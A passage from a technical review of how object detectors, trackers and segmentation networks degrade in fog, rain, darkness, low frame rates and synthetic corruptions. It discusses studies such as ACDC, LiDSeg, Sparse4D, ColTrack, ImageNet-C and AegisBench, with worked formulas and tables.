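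That is slow progress for four years, but the scores do not measure how trackers perform in typical bad weather. Noman and colleagues ran two good trackers on about 400 videos and kept the 120 on which both had great difficulty, which excluded easier cases such as a car that is easy to follow through drizzle. AVisT also has only a handful of videos for most kinds of difficulty, so it is a weak basis for ranking which kinds are hardest.

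In AVisT, Noman and colleagues tested two versions of the MixFormer tracker, one of them trained on a much larger set of photographs. The larger training set raised the AUC from 54.4 to 58.4 in the weather videos but made no difference in videos where water, smoke, glare or another object obstructed the view. This may be because weather often makes objects look unfamiliar while obstructions remove them from the image, but two versions of one tracker aren't enough to confirm that.

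### Testing detectors trained only in clear weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. Three were versions of YOLO, which finds objects in a single pass. The other two were Faster R-CNN, which uses two stages, and DETR, which is based on a transformer. The researchers tested how well the detectors found cars, buses, trucks and people, first in other clear BDD100K images and then, without further training, in ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images.

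They measured the loss as

Drop = max(0, (mAP in clear weather − mAP in the condition) / mAP in clear weather) × 100%,

counting a box as correct at an IoU of at least 0.5. The figure of 53.58% for YOLO11m at night is a drop and not a score. The detector's mAP fell from 68.2 in clear weather to 31.7 at night, and the difference is 53.58% of 68.2.

Night was the worst condition for all five detectors, with drops of 50% to 63%. Rain lowered their scores by 19% to 35% and snow by 16% to 24%. Fog lowered them by at most 3%, and three of the five had no drop. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, which the formula records as a drop of zero.

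This ranking depends heavily on rare vehicles. mAP gives each class equal weight, but the fog images contain only 23 buses and the night images only 22 trucks. YOLO11m did unusually well on those 23 buses and missed most of the 22 trucks. The last column below shows the drop recalculated using only the published scores for cars and people.

| Condition | YOLO11m, mAP | Drop, all four classes | Drop, cars and people |
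|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 68.2 | | |
| Fog | 68.8 | 0% | 4.8% |
| Snow | 51.6 | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| Rain | 51.7 | 24.1% | 13.5% |
| Night | 31.7 | 53.6% | 27.2% |

The detectors still do worst at night and second worst in rain, but fog and snow now affect them about equally. When only people are counted, four of the five detectors lost more accuracy in fog than in snow.

Mahin and colleagues took their clear and bad-weather images from different datasets, so the camera, the country and the look of the vehicles changed along with the weather. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of weather, although they describe it that way. ACDC's own clear images would have made a better baseline, and about 1,500 of them have labels. The rain result needs extra caution because the test used 1,661 rain images but ACDC has only 1,000 labelled ones, so some must have come from elsewhere in the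 dataset.

Comparing detectors by relative drop can also make a weaker one look better. Faster R-CNN lost the smallest share of its score at night, but it started lower and ended at 27.8, below YOLO11m's 31.7.

The researchers also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. For YOLO11m it was 0.021 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, so the model's confidence was realistic in both conditions. But at night YOLO11m found only 36% of the people at the confidence setting used, and those it missed did not affect the calibration error, which covers only the boxes a detector produces.

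### Segmentation at three fog densities

The label "fog" can cover anything from slight haze to fog too thick to see through, and ACDC does not sort its images by measured density. Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog to clear Cityscapes images at three set densities, β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which leave 61%, 37% and 13.5% of the direct light at 100 m. The scene, camera and labels stay the same, so any change in score comes from the fog.

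*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) used these images to train and test a method that makes small segmentation networks more robust. The method adds a second encoder to an existing network. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the clear image from this encoder's features, as in ELVIS. After training, LiDSeg discards the decoder but keeps the second encoder, and a small gating component controls how much each of that encoder's features contributes to the segmentation.

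The table gives mIoU for BiSeNetV2, a small network designed for speed, and for Mask2Former, a much larger one.

| Network | Clear | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| BiSeNetV2, enlarged and trained on fog | 70.4 | 64.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 |
| Mask2Former | 83.5 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 70.8 |
| BiSeNetV2 with LiDSeg | 76.7 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 74.2 |

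LiDSeg lost 2.5 points between clear weather and the densest fog, while the ordinary BiSeNetV2 lost 14.9. The enlarged network had as many parameters as the LiDSeg version and trained on the same sequence of fog densities, so neither size nor exposure to fog explains the difference. Reconstruction appears to matter a great deal, since the average over the three densities fell from 75.4 to 66.7 without it.

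LiDSeg's mIoU of 74.2 also means that the densest images still contained most of the information needed for this task, and that the ordinary network lost accuracy largely because it didn't use that information. This conclusion is limited to mIoU, which counts pixels and so depends mostly on large and nearby surfaces. A distant pedestrian may not have been visible in the same images.

Leta and colleagues also tested the network on two small collections of real foggy street scenes, without training it on any real fog. It scored 53.5 on Foggy Zurich and 50.4 on Foggy Driving, while the best earlier methods in their comparison scored 46.8 and 49.9. The gain on Foggy Driving is small, and both scores are more than 20 points below the network's result in dense artificial fog. Different streets and cameras account for some of that gap, but real fog is also patchier than fog computed from a single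 value of β.

The Foggy Cityscapes results show that fog can reduce accuracy. By Mahin and colleagues' formula, the ordinary BiSeNetV2 lost 12% in the lightest fog and 22% in the densest, while their detectors lost at most 3% in ACDC's fog. The tasks differ, since a detector's box can be correct even when its contents are hazy, whereas segmentation has to classify every pixel.

### Why the ranking of conditions changes

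Even on ACDC, fog's rank among the conditions varies. The scores below can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the rows differ in task, classes and training data.

| Test on ACDC images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K (Mahin and colleagues) | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 |
| Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes (Sakaridis and colleagues) | 19.7 | 23.9 | 29.2 | 14.4 |
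| LiDSeg, validation images (Leta and colleagues) | 76.7 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 55–56 |
| LiDSeg, test images (Leta and colleagues) | 74.0 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 64.6 |

The same type of detector performed best in fog in one study and second-worst in the other. A version of LiDSeg built on a larger network and trained further on ACDC performed best in fog on the validation images but second-worst on the test images. Leta and colleagues attribute the good validation result to the earlier training on artificial fog, but that training did not make fog the model's best condition on the test images.

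The choice of images is a more likely explanation. ACDC has only 100 fog images in its validation set and 500 in its test set, and the two sets come from different places. The test labels are not public, so Mahin and colleagues probably used the training and validation images, where fog seems to be relatively easy. The content of the images can matter more than the weather. The Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes scored 29.2 in snow but 25.9 on ACDC's clear images, and snow is unlikely to have improved its score.

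Severity can also reverse the ranking of fog and rain by difficulty. On a street where every car is within 20 m, thin fog removes little contrast, while a downpour may cover the windscreen with water. On an open road, dense fog hides the distant cars, and light rain would be easier. Both comparisons would appear in a results table as "fog" and "rain".

In Yao and colleagues' tests, the condition that hurt trackers most depended on the type of footage. They ran trackers on two video collections with artificial darkness, fog and rain. Most of the trackers did worst in the dark on GOT-10k, which consists of general videos, and worst in fog on DTB70, which consists of drone videos. Drones often film from far away, and if the artificial fog thickens with distance as real fog does, it would hide more of what they film.

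Night had the worst score in every row of the ACDC table, so its ranking is much more certain than fog's. A fog score means little without the visibility and the distance to the objects. A detector that loses no accuracy in ACDC's fog could still miss a pedestrian 100 m away on a foggy motorway.

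## Low frame rate

Frame rate is the number of images per second that a camera records or a perception model processes. A low frame rate makes association, the matching of each object in one image to the same object in the next, harder because people and cars move further between images and may turn or pass behind something. This difficulty can remain even when every image is sharp and well lit and a detector finds every object in it.

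Low frame rates are common because fewer images take less storage, bandwidth and computation. The SA-FARI wildlife videos, for example, run at 6 frames per second. A model may also process fewer frames than the camera captures. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that receive 30 or more frames per second from a drone but process only about five.

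### Frame rate, exposure, delay and dropped frames

The frame interval is the time from one frame to the next, which is 0.1 seconds at 10 frames per second. Exposure time, which affects motion blur, can be far shorter than the interval. A camera that takes one frame per second with an exposure of 1/500 second produces sharp images with almost a full second missing between them.

Processing delay is the time between the capture of a frame and the model's output for it. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested trackers on 122-megapixel drone images taken 2 seconds apart. The software has to cut each image into tiles and search them separately, so even the small YOLOv8n detector needs about 4.9 seconds per image. Several computers in parallel could still deliver a result every 2 seconds, but each result would describe the scene as it was almost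 5 seconds earlier. A single computer would have to skip images to keep up, so the delay would lower the frame rate as well.

Dropped frames never reach the model, perhaps because of a poor connection. If a stream of 10 frames per second loses three in a row, the frames on either side of the loss are 0.4 seconds apart. A tracker that ignores the time stamps treats this gap as 0.1 seconds and looks for each moving object too close to its last position.

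### How far an object moves between frames

Many trackers compare each new box with the boxes from the previous frame and match those that overlap most. Suppose a box of width w moves sideways by a distance d without changing size. The old and new boxes share a strip of width w − d and together cover a width of w + d. Their height is the same, so it cancels out:

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d).

Once d reaches w, the boxes no longer overlap and the IoU is 0. The table gives the values for a person 0.5 m wide who walks across the view at 1.4 m/s.

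| Frames per second | Distance walked between frames | IoU of old and new boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 m | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.14 m | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.28 m | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.70 m | 0 |
| 1 | 1.40 m | 0 |

A tracker that requires an IoU of at least 0.3 would lose this person at 5 frames per second. Below 2.8 frames per second, the person's bounding boxes in consecutive frames would not overlap.

The IoU depends on how many of its own widths an object travels per second, which is 2.8 for the walker. A bicycle 1.8 m long at 5 m/s also travels 2.8 lengths per second, and a car 4.5 m long at 50 km/h travels 3.1. A low frame rate therefore affects all three about equally when the camera sees them from the side. A runner at 4 m/s travels 8 widths per second and has an IoU of 0.11 at 10 frames per second. Someone walking straight towards the camera hardly moves sideways and is much easier to match.

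Large movements also cause wrong matches. If two people walk in single file at 1.4 m/s, 1.4 m apart, then at one frame per second the follower's new box lands where the leader's old box was, and the tracker gives the follower the leader's identity. Both boxes are correct, so detection accuracy (DetA) does not change, but association accuracy (AssA) falls.

### Predicting the next position

Most trackers that use overlap also predict where each object will be, usually by assuming constant velocity, and compare the new boxes with the predicted ones. If a pedestrian keeps a steady pace, the predicted box is in the right place even at one frame per second.

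But the tracker needs at least two matched detections to estimate a velocity. At one frame per second, a newly detected pedestrian's second box is 1.4 m from the first, and the two do not overlap. A tracker that relies on overlap cannot match them, so it never obtains a velocity to predict with.

Prediction also fails when objects speed up, brake or turn. An object with velocity v and constant acceleration a travels vΔt + ½aΔt² in a frame interval Δt. A prediction from velocity alone covers only vΔt, so its error is

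error = ½aΔt²,

which is also the relation that Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues (2026), in *MotionSync*, use to judge whether a match is physically possible. Halving the frame rate makes the error four times as large. The table shows the effect for the same person accelerating at 1 m/s², which is roughly what happens when someone sets off from a kerb.

| Frames per second | Prediction error | IoU of predicted and new boxes |
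|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06 cm | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.5 cm | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2 cm | 0.92 |
| 2 | 12.5 cm | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50 cm | 0 |

With prediction, tracking is easy at 5 frames per second and workable at 2, but it still fails at 1. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tracker knows the exact velocity at the last frame. If it calculates velocity from the last two positions, the value is half an interval out of date and the prediction error doubles, which lowers the IoU at 2 frames per second to 0.33.

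A missed detection doubles the interval between detections of that object, which quadruples the error. Darkness and fog cause missed detections, so they do more harm when the frame rate is already low.

### A warehouse at 1 to 30 frames per second

In *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (February 2026), Anderson, Silva and colleagues measured how far the frame rate can fall before tracking suffers. They tested Sparse4D, a model that combines the views of several fixed cameras to locate and follow objects in three dimensions. The test video was five minutes of a computer-generated warehouse at 30 frames per second. They simulated lower rates by skipping frames at regular intervals and scored every run on the same 300 frames, one per second.

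| Frames per second | HOTA | DetA | AssA | Average unbroken track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 43.1 | 251.6 s |
| 10 | 43.0 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 298.5 s |
| 5 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 298.5 s |
| 3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 268.5 s |
| 2 | 39.4 | 43.1 | 36.5 | 199.3 s |
| 1 | 31.1 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 156.6 s |

Nine out of ten frames were unnecessary for the tracking score in this warehouse. When the frame rate dropped from 3 frames per second to 1, AssA fell by more than a third while DetA barely changed. The drop begins close to 2.8 frames per second, the rate at which a walker's boxes in consecutive frames stop overlapping. That may be partly coincidence, since Sparse4D matches objects by learned features and position in the room, not just by overlap in the image.

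The averages include static objects, which are easy to follow at any frame rate. When Anderson and colleagues looked at each class separately, people and transport robots lost association accuracy and the static classes did not. The loss for moving objects was therefore probably larger than the average loss in the table.

The same model did far worse on WILDTRACK, which is real footage of pedestrians from seven outdoor cameras at 2 frames per second. Its HOTA was 3.9, and filtering out doubtful detections raised it only to 6.3. Low frame rate can't explain the whole drop, because the model scored 39.4 at 2 frames per second in the warehouse. WILDTRACK also has a different layout, real blur and compression, and small synchronisation errors between cameras.

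A version of Sparse4D trained on more varied images and on frame rates from 1 to 30 frames per second detected pedestrians in WILDTRACK with an average precision of 0.856, up from 0.751 without this training. Anderson and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from the varied frame rates. They also did not publish comparable tracking scores for the two versions, so it is unclear whether the training helped the model keep track of each pedestrian's identity.

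### How the choice of frames can hide the damage

Anderson and colleagues scored the same frames each time because the usual method can inflate scores at low frame rates. Ozbulak, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) show in *Less is More?* how misleading that method can be. They ran SAM 2 on 15 clips of gallbladder operations, recorded at 25 frames per second. Given the correct mask of an object in the first frame, SAM 2 tracked it at 1, 10, 15, 20 or 25 frames per second.

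They scored the results in three ways. The "sampled" scheme averages the IoU over the frames that SAM 2 processed, so a ten-second clip contributes 250 frames at the full rate but only 10 at one frame per second. The "anchor" scheme uses only the first frame of each second, whatever the processing rate. The "streaming" scheme uses all 25 frames of every second and keeps the latest mask until SAM 2 produces a new one, as a screen in an operating theatre would.

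The table shows one clip, with scores for the liver, which moves little, and for a grasper, the instrument that moves most.

| Scoring scheme | Grasper, 1 fps | Grasper, 25 fps | Liver, 1 fps | Liver, 25 fps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 91.2 | 86.9 | 97.2 | 96.9 |
| Anchor | 91.2 | 90.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Streaming | 57.5 | 86.9 | 90.9 | 96.9 |

Under the sampled scheme, which scores each run on the frames it processed, processing one frame per second scores higher than processing all 25. Almost all of this advantage comes from scoring different frames. Under the anchor scheme, which scores both runs on the same frames, the two rates are nearly equal. The full-rate run scored lower on the frames between the anchors, which the slow run did not process.

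The first frame may also have inflated the slow run's score. The sampled scheme always includes that frame, even though SAM 2 received the correct answer for it. In a ten-second clip, the first frame makes up 1/10 of the score at 1 frame per second and 1/250 at 25 frames per second.

In the streaming scheme, the mask on screen at one frame per second is 0.48 seconds old on average. The liver hardly moves in that time, but the grasper often does, and its score drops by 29 points. The full frame rate had the higher streaming score in 44 of the study's 45 combinations of clip and object. The one exception appears to be a misprint, with the row's figures in reverse order.

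Some of the study's other figures should be read with caution. At one frame per second, the sampled and anchor schemes cover the same frames and should give the same score. The scores match for both objects in the table, but in another clip the grasper scored 83.9 under one scheme and 96.2 under the other.

The right scheme depends on the use. An ecologist who wants to know where an animal was at each second can rely on anchor frames. The streaming score matters for a surgeon guided by an overlay or a car that has to brake. Ozbulak and colleagues also showed surgeons, nurses and engineers pairs of videos without telling them the frame rates, and nobody preferred the overlay with the lower rate. Most described it as choppy and out of sync.

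The streaming scheme still assumes that each mask appears the moment the camera captures the frame. Zhu and colleagues remove that assumption with a score called streaming-HOTA, which compares the true positions at each moment with the newest output available by then. If a pipeline takes 4.9 seconds and frames arrive every 2 seconds, its output for a frame becomes available three frames later. They found that the pipeline with the best ordinary HOTA can rank lower on streaming-HOTA, and that the effect of delay varies much more across pipelines for association than for detection.

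### Dancers, traffic and moving cameras

The warehouse had fixed cameras and many slow or stationary objects. In *Collaborative Tracking Learning for Frame-Rate-Insensitive Multi-Object Tracking*, Liu, Wu and Fu (2023) tested their tracker, ColTrack, on harder footage of pedestrians (MOT17), groups of dancers (DanceTrack) and driving (BDD100K). They ran the tests with all frames, with one frame in six and with one in ten.

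The table gives HOTA for three methods of matching objects between frames, all built on the same detector. ByteTrack relies on motion prediction and box overlap. The other two learn to find each tracked object again from its appearance and last position.

| Matching method | MOT17, all frames | MOT17, 1 in 10 | DanceTrack, all frames | DanceTrack, 1 in 10 | BDD100K, all frames | BDD100K, 1 in 10 |
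|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 65.2 | 55.9 | 45.8 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 21.3 |
| Learned, using the last frame | 64.9 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 42.3 | 41.0 |
| ColTrack | 65.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 44.6 |

ByteTrack lost 14% of its score on MOT17, 41% on DanceTrack and 37% on BDD100K. Dancers change direction abruptly, which makes constant velocity a poor assumption, and in BDD100K the camera is on a moving car. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the original videos' frame rates differ.

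ColTrack stores up to three numerical descriptions of each object, taken from different earlier frames. The network uses each description to search the new frame. It starts from the object's last box but can look well beyond it, so the old and new boxes don't have to overlap. The descriptions then exchange information, which helps if the object was partly hidden in one of the earlier frames. Most of the benefit comes from learned matching, which raised HOTA from 30.8 to 58.4 when it replaced ByteTrack on DanceTrack with one frame in six. The rest of ColTrack's design raised it to 61.9.

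That 61.9 is higher than the 57.9 ColTrack scored with all frames. Liu and colleagues do not specify which frames they scored. If they scored only the frames they kept, the same bias as in the surgical study could explain the apparent improvement. Comparing trackers at the same frame rate is safer.

An older tracker, described in *Multiple Object Tracking from appearance by hierarchically clustering tracklets* (Girbau, Marqués and Satoh, 2022), relied even more heavily on appearance. It grouped similar-looking detections within six-frame windows into short tracks, then merged these into longer ones. Position and time only made a merge easier or harder. With one frame in 30 from the MOT17 training videos, it scored a HOTA of 62.1, compared with 50.3 for Trackformer, an early tracker with learned matching, and 44.6 for ByteTrack. It forms its final tracks by merging across the whole video,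 so it suits recordings better than live use.

Appearance is a weak clue when objects look alike. On the DanceTrack test videos, where many dancers wear similar clothes, Girbau and colleagues got an AssA of 29.9 even at the full frame rate, compared with 63.4 on MOT17. Wang and colleagues showed with filtered videos that darkness also weakens appearance matching. Tracking is likely to be especially difficult in dark recordings at a low frame rate, because darkness makes appearance unreliable and the long interval between frames makes motion unreliable.

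A moving camera shifts everything in the image, including parked cars. If a drone camera with a 60-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide turns at 10 degrees per second, the scene moves about 11 pixels between frames at 30 frames per second and 64 pixels at 5. For a parked vehicle 40 pixels wide, the IoU between its boxes in consecutive frames falls from 0.58 to 0. Prediction can compensate for a steady turn but not for sudden movements of the drone.

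Kostiv and colleagues matched vehicles between frames of drone footage using learned features that describe both the vehicles and their surroundings. At about 5 frames per second, their tracker scored 48.3 HOTA and 51.8 AssA. When they shrank the images used for matching from 1,280 to 160 pixels across, HOTA fell only to 46.6, although many vehicles then covered fewer than 32 pixels in total. The researchers conclude that surroundings such as terrain and nearby buildings helped to identify the vehicles. This is plausible because so few pixels hold little detail, but they did not test the tracker with the surroundings removed. They also did not test it at a higher frame rate, so we cannot tell from their scores how much the low frame rate reduced accuracy. The tracker performs poorly when a vehicle leaves the view for more than a couple of seconds.

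At high frame rates, more frames bring only small gains. *Motion-aware Sparse Pipeline for Lightweight Object Tracking* (Wei, Liu et al., 2026) compares two small trackers on videos of fast-moving objects at 30 and 240 frames per second. At the higher rate, AUC rose from 66.2 to 68.7 for MaST-tiny, which concentrates its computation near the object's last position, and from 65.1 to 65.8 for OSTrack-Tiny, which does not use the last position in this way. MaST-tiny processes 152 frames per second on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and drones, so it could not use all 240 frames live on that device.

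### Matching rules that adapt to the frame rate

Many trackers use a rule called a gate to discard implausible matches before choosing among the rest. A gate with a fixed distance limit works only at the frame rate for which the developer chose that limit.

An early version of MotionSync, Ahuja and colleagues' tracker for driving data, rejected a match if the object had moved too far sideways from its last position. The limit was a distance in metres, fitted at 10 frames per second. The nuScenes driving dataset has 2 frames per second, so the same manoeuvre produces five times the displacement between frames. The tracker rejected correct matches, and its AMOTA, a version of MOTA averaged over different levels of recall, was 8.5 to 9.8 points lower than that of the tracker it was based on.

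The revised gate measures the distance from the predicted position instead of the last one. It rejects a match if the sideways part of that distance exceeds

d_max = max(d₀, γ × speed × Δt).

The limit is the larger of d₀ and γ times the distance the object covers in one frame interval. The fixed allowance d₀ keeps the limit above zero for parked cars. With γ = 0.2 and a smaller d₀, a car moving at 10 m/s could be up to 0.2 m off to the side at 10 frames per second and up to 1 m off at 2 frames per second.

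MotionSync also calculates the acceleration that a match would require. Rearranging the formula for the prediction error gives a = 2 × distance / Δt². If a detection is 0.5 m from the predicted position, the match would require 100 m/s² at 10 frames per second, which is more than any car can achieve. At 2 frames per second it would require 4 m/s², which is firm braking. The tracker penalises matches whose required acceleration exceeds a physical limit for the type of object, and the limit is the same at any frame rate.

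MotionSync scored 75.2 on nuScenes with the new rules, compared with 74.0 for the tracker it was based on. The full system also corrects its tracks afterwards using later frames, so the rules may not account for all of the gain. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the same video at several frame rates, so the explanation for the earlier loss remains an inference, though the arithmetic supports it.

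These rules stop a tracker from rejecting correct matches, but they can't recover the motion between frames. If acceleration is limited to 4 m/s², a car may be up to 2 cm from its predicted position at 10 frames per second, 50 cm at 2 and 2 m at 1. A larger permitted area is more likely to contain another car.

### Memory counted in frames

A memory that holds a fixed number of frames covers more time at a lower frame rate. The six recent frames in SAM 2's memory bank cover 0.2 seconds of video at 30 fps, 1 second at 6 fps, and 6 seconds at 1 fps.

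A memory that spans more time can help when something blocks the view. At 30 frames per second, a raindrop that hides a cyclist for half a second spoils all six recent frames in memory, but at 6 frames per second it spoils only three. The drawback is that at one frame per second, a wrong mask stays in memory for 6 seconds. By then the cyclist may have turned or ridden into shadow and look quite different from the older views.

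In one clip from the surgical study, a lower frame rate may have improved the masks themselves. On identical anchor frames, SAM 2 scored 90.2 for the gallbladder at one frame per second and 76.7 at 25. The longer memory may have helped, or errors may have had fewer frames to build up over. The evidence is weak because the clip's scores at 25 frames per second differ between schemes that should agree, as do those of some other clips.

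When given one frame in six, ColTrack worked best with three stored descriptions per object. Performance declined with more than three, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise from the additional descriptions.

Other settings counted in frames also cover more time at a lower frame rate. ColTrack keeps a lost object for up to five frames, which is 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second and 5 seconds at 1. Girbau and colleagues make it harder to join two short tracks more than 40 frames apart, which is 1.3 seconds at 30 frames per second but 40 seconds at 1, long enough for several similarly dressed people to walk past. A developer who lowers the frame rate without converting such settings to seconds also changes how long the tracker keeps a lost object and which tracks it joins.

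## Tests with artificially degraded images

Many robustness tests take labeled images, add a corruption (a specified degradation such as noise or fog), and compare a model's scores on the original and corrupted versions. For example, a tester can darken a well-lit photograph in software or skip frames of a good video. Only the corruption differs between the two versions, so it must account for any change in score. It is harder to establish how far the result carries over to real darkness or rain.

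### ImageNet-C and its measures

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test whose design later tests followed. It uses photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for testing classifiers, which are models that name the object in a picture. Software adds 15 types of corruption from four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression). It applies each type at five levels of severity, producing 75 damaged versions of every photograph.

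Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions used in the test, because they want to measure how well a model handles corruptions absent from its training. In earlier work that they cite, training on one type of blur did not help with other types.

For each corruption, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates E₁ to E₅ at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a fixed yardstick:

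CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (E₁ + … + E₅ for AlexNet).

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values as a percentage, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100 and lower is better.

mCE reflects all the errors a model makes on corrupted images, including those it would have made anyway. The absolute drop, which is the clean score minus the corrupted score, isolates the loss. Dividing the absolute drop by the clean score gives the relative drop, the measure that Mahin and colleagues used. These measures can rank the same two models differently, as in this invented example with one corruption and a yardstick model that is wrong on 70% of the corrupted images.

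| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 80% | 50% | A |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 56% | 30% | A |
| Corruption error | 63 | 100 | A |
| Absolute drop | 24 points | 20 points | B |
| Relative drop | 30% | 40% | A |

Model B lost fewer points only because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a real example. ResNet-50, a newer network, had an mCE of 76.7, far better than AlexNet's 100. They also calculated a "relative mCE", which divides a model's increase in errors by AlexNet's increase and so, despite its name, compares absolute drops. By that measure, ResNet was slightly less robust than AlexNet. ResNet-50 was wrong on 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet on 43.5%, so much of the newer network's advantage existed before any corruption.

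Someone choosing a detector for foggy roads should compare scores in fog, not the drop from clear-weather scores, because a detector that does poorly in clear weather can have a small drop and still do poorly in fog. The drop is more useful for measuring how fog affects a detector. mCE also weights all 15 corruptions and all five severities equally, although a given camera may meet mild noise every night and frost on the lens twice a year.

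### AegisBench: searching for people from the air

Rescue teams fly drones after floods, in wildfire smoke and at night, but the two standard image collections for training person detectors, HERIDAL and SARD, come from calm, clear days. Vinaykumar and Kamasani built AegisBench to measure the difference. HERIDAL contains high-altitude photographs of wilderness, each 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, with 337 people in 101 test images. SARD contains video frames from lower-flying drones, with actors playing injured or lost people. AegisBench uses a copy of SARD with frames of 640 × 640 pixels and 1,097 people in 862 test images.

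They trained three detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR) on clean images from each collection. For each detector, they chose the confidence threshold that worked best on clean validation images and kept it in every condition, because a team in the field can't retune it for a type of weather without labeled images of that weather. Nine corruptions at three severities, plus the clean images, make 28 conditions, which gives 168 combinations of condition, detector and collection.

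The table gives recall, the percentage of people found, at the highest severity. Each range runs from the worst detector to the best.

| Corruption | How the software produces it | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.5–79.2 | 87.9–89.1 |
| Sun glint on water | Saturated patches with a glow around them | 61.4–68.2 | 62.9–66.6 |
| Standing water | A half-transparent murky layer over part of the image | 32.6–47.2 | 45.9–49.5 |
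| Muddy water | Colours shifted towards brown, less contrast | 2.4–16.3 | 7.4–19.1 |
| Smoke | The fog equation with an uneven grey haze | 14.8–40.7 | 30.3–39.1 |
| Firelight | Warmer colours and a thin orange haze | 8.6–40.1 | 9.9–40.7 |
| Dust | The fog equation with a patchy brown haze, plus grain | 7.1–10.4 | 5.0–16.0 |
| Rain | Streaks over a slightly blurred and darkened image | 0.3–5.6 | 77.8–85.5 |
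| Motion blur | Smearing in one random direction | 0–0.3 | 32.9–47.8 |
| Low light | Fewer photons, a blue tint, photon noise and read noise | 0 | 0 |

YOLOv11's mean recall over all 27 corrupted versions of SARD was 54%, but it found 89% of the people in the lightest rain and nobody in the darkest images (the last row). An average conceals that failure. If recall in the darkest images had been 50% instead of zero, the mean would have risen by less than two points.

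Severity levels can be compared only within one type of corruption. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used 20 images to check that each increase in severity changed a stated quantity, such as contrast or brightness, in the right direction. At the highest severity, images with smoke and dust have almost the same contrast, but YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in SARD with smoke and 6% with dust. The researchers did not test whether colour, patchiness or grain explains the difference.

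Most errors were missed detections. The remaining boxes were usually still on the person, so an operator watching a dark flight would often see no boxes at all, just as over empty ground. Sun glint also caused false alarms, which rose from 33 to 655 for Faster R-CNN on SARD. Reporting only recall would omit this increase.

### From dim images to no detections

The zeros in low light do not depend on one type of detector, but the route to zero does.

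| Light remaining | Faster R-CNN, HERIDAL | RT-DETR, HERIDAL | YOLOv11, HERIDAL | Faster R-CNN, SARD | RT-DETR, SARD | YOLOv11, SARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 45.1 | 0 | 4.7 | 41.9 | 26.0 | 18.4 |
| 13% | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The darkest level cuts the light by 4.47 stops, where each stop halves it, and the researchers compare this to a dim exposure at dusk. A poorly chosen confidence threshold does not explain the zeros, because mAP, which includes detections at every confidence, was at most 1 out of 100. Two more training runs of YOLOv11 on SARD also ended at zero.

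The darkened images still held some usable information. At a third of the original light, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in the HERIDAL photographs, while RT-DETR found none. Vinaykumar and Kamasani then retrained the SARD detectors with added images at the two milder light levels. At the darkest level, which they kept out of training, recall rose from zero to 12% for Faster R-CNN, 6% for RT-DETR and 19% for YOLOv11. In the other corrupted conditions, the retraining changed average recall by +3.7 points for Faster R-CNN, −4.3 for RT-DETR and −1.9 for YOLOv11.

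The simulated darkness may also be harsher than a camera's output. The software leaves the picture dark, whereas a camera on automatic settings would raise its gain. Raising the gain recovered about two thirds of the loss in the darkest photographs of Pais and colleagues. Vinaykumar and Kamasani list the separate effects of brightness and noise as an open question and propose a test at equal mean brightness.

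They also ran the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on 300 real night images from VisDrone, another drone collection, where it found 2 of 759 people. The failure may not be due to darkness, because VisDrone's night images show lit city streets and its pedestrians differ from SARD's actors in size and surroundings. Nobody ran the detector on the same streets by day. If it had missed most people there too, darkness would explain little of the failure. The version retrained on dark images had gained 19 points in simulated darkness, but it found only 4 of the 759 people in the VisDrone images.

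### Why rain and blur changed places

Rain was the mildest corruption on SARD and one of the worst on HERIDAL. This may be because the software sets the length of motion blur and rain streaks as a fraction of the image's width, which is a simpler explanation than drone altitude. At the highest severity, rain streaks are about 120 pixels long on a HERIDAL photograph and about 19 on a SARD frame, while motion blur is 100 and 16 pixels long, respectively.

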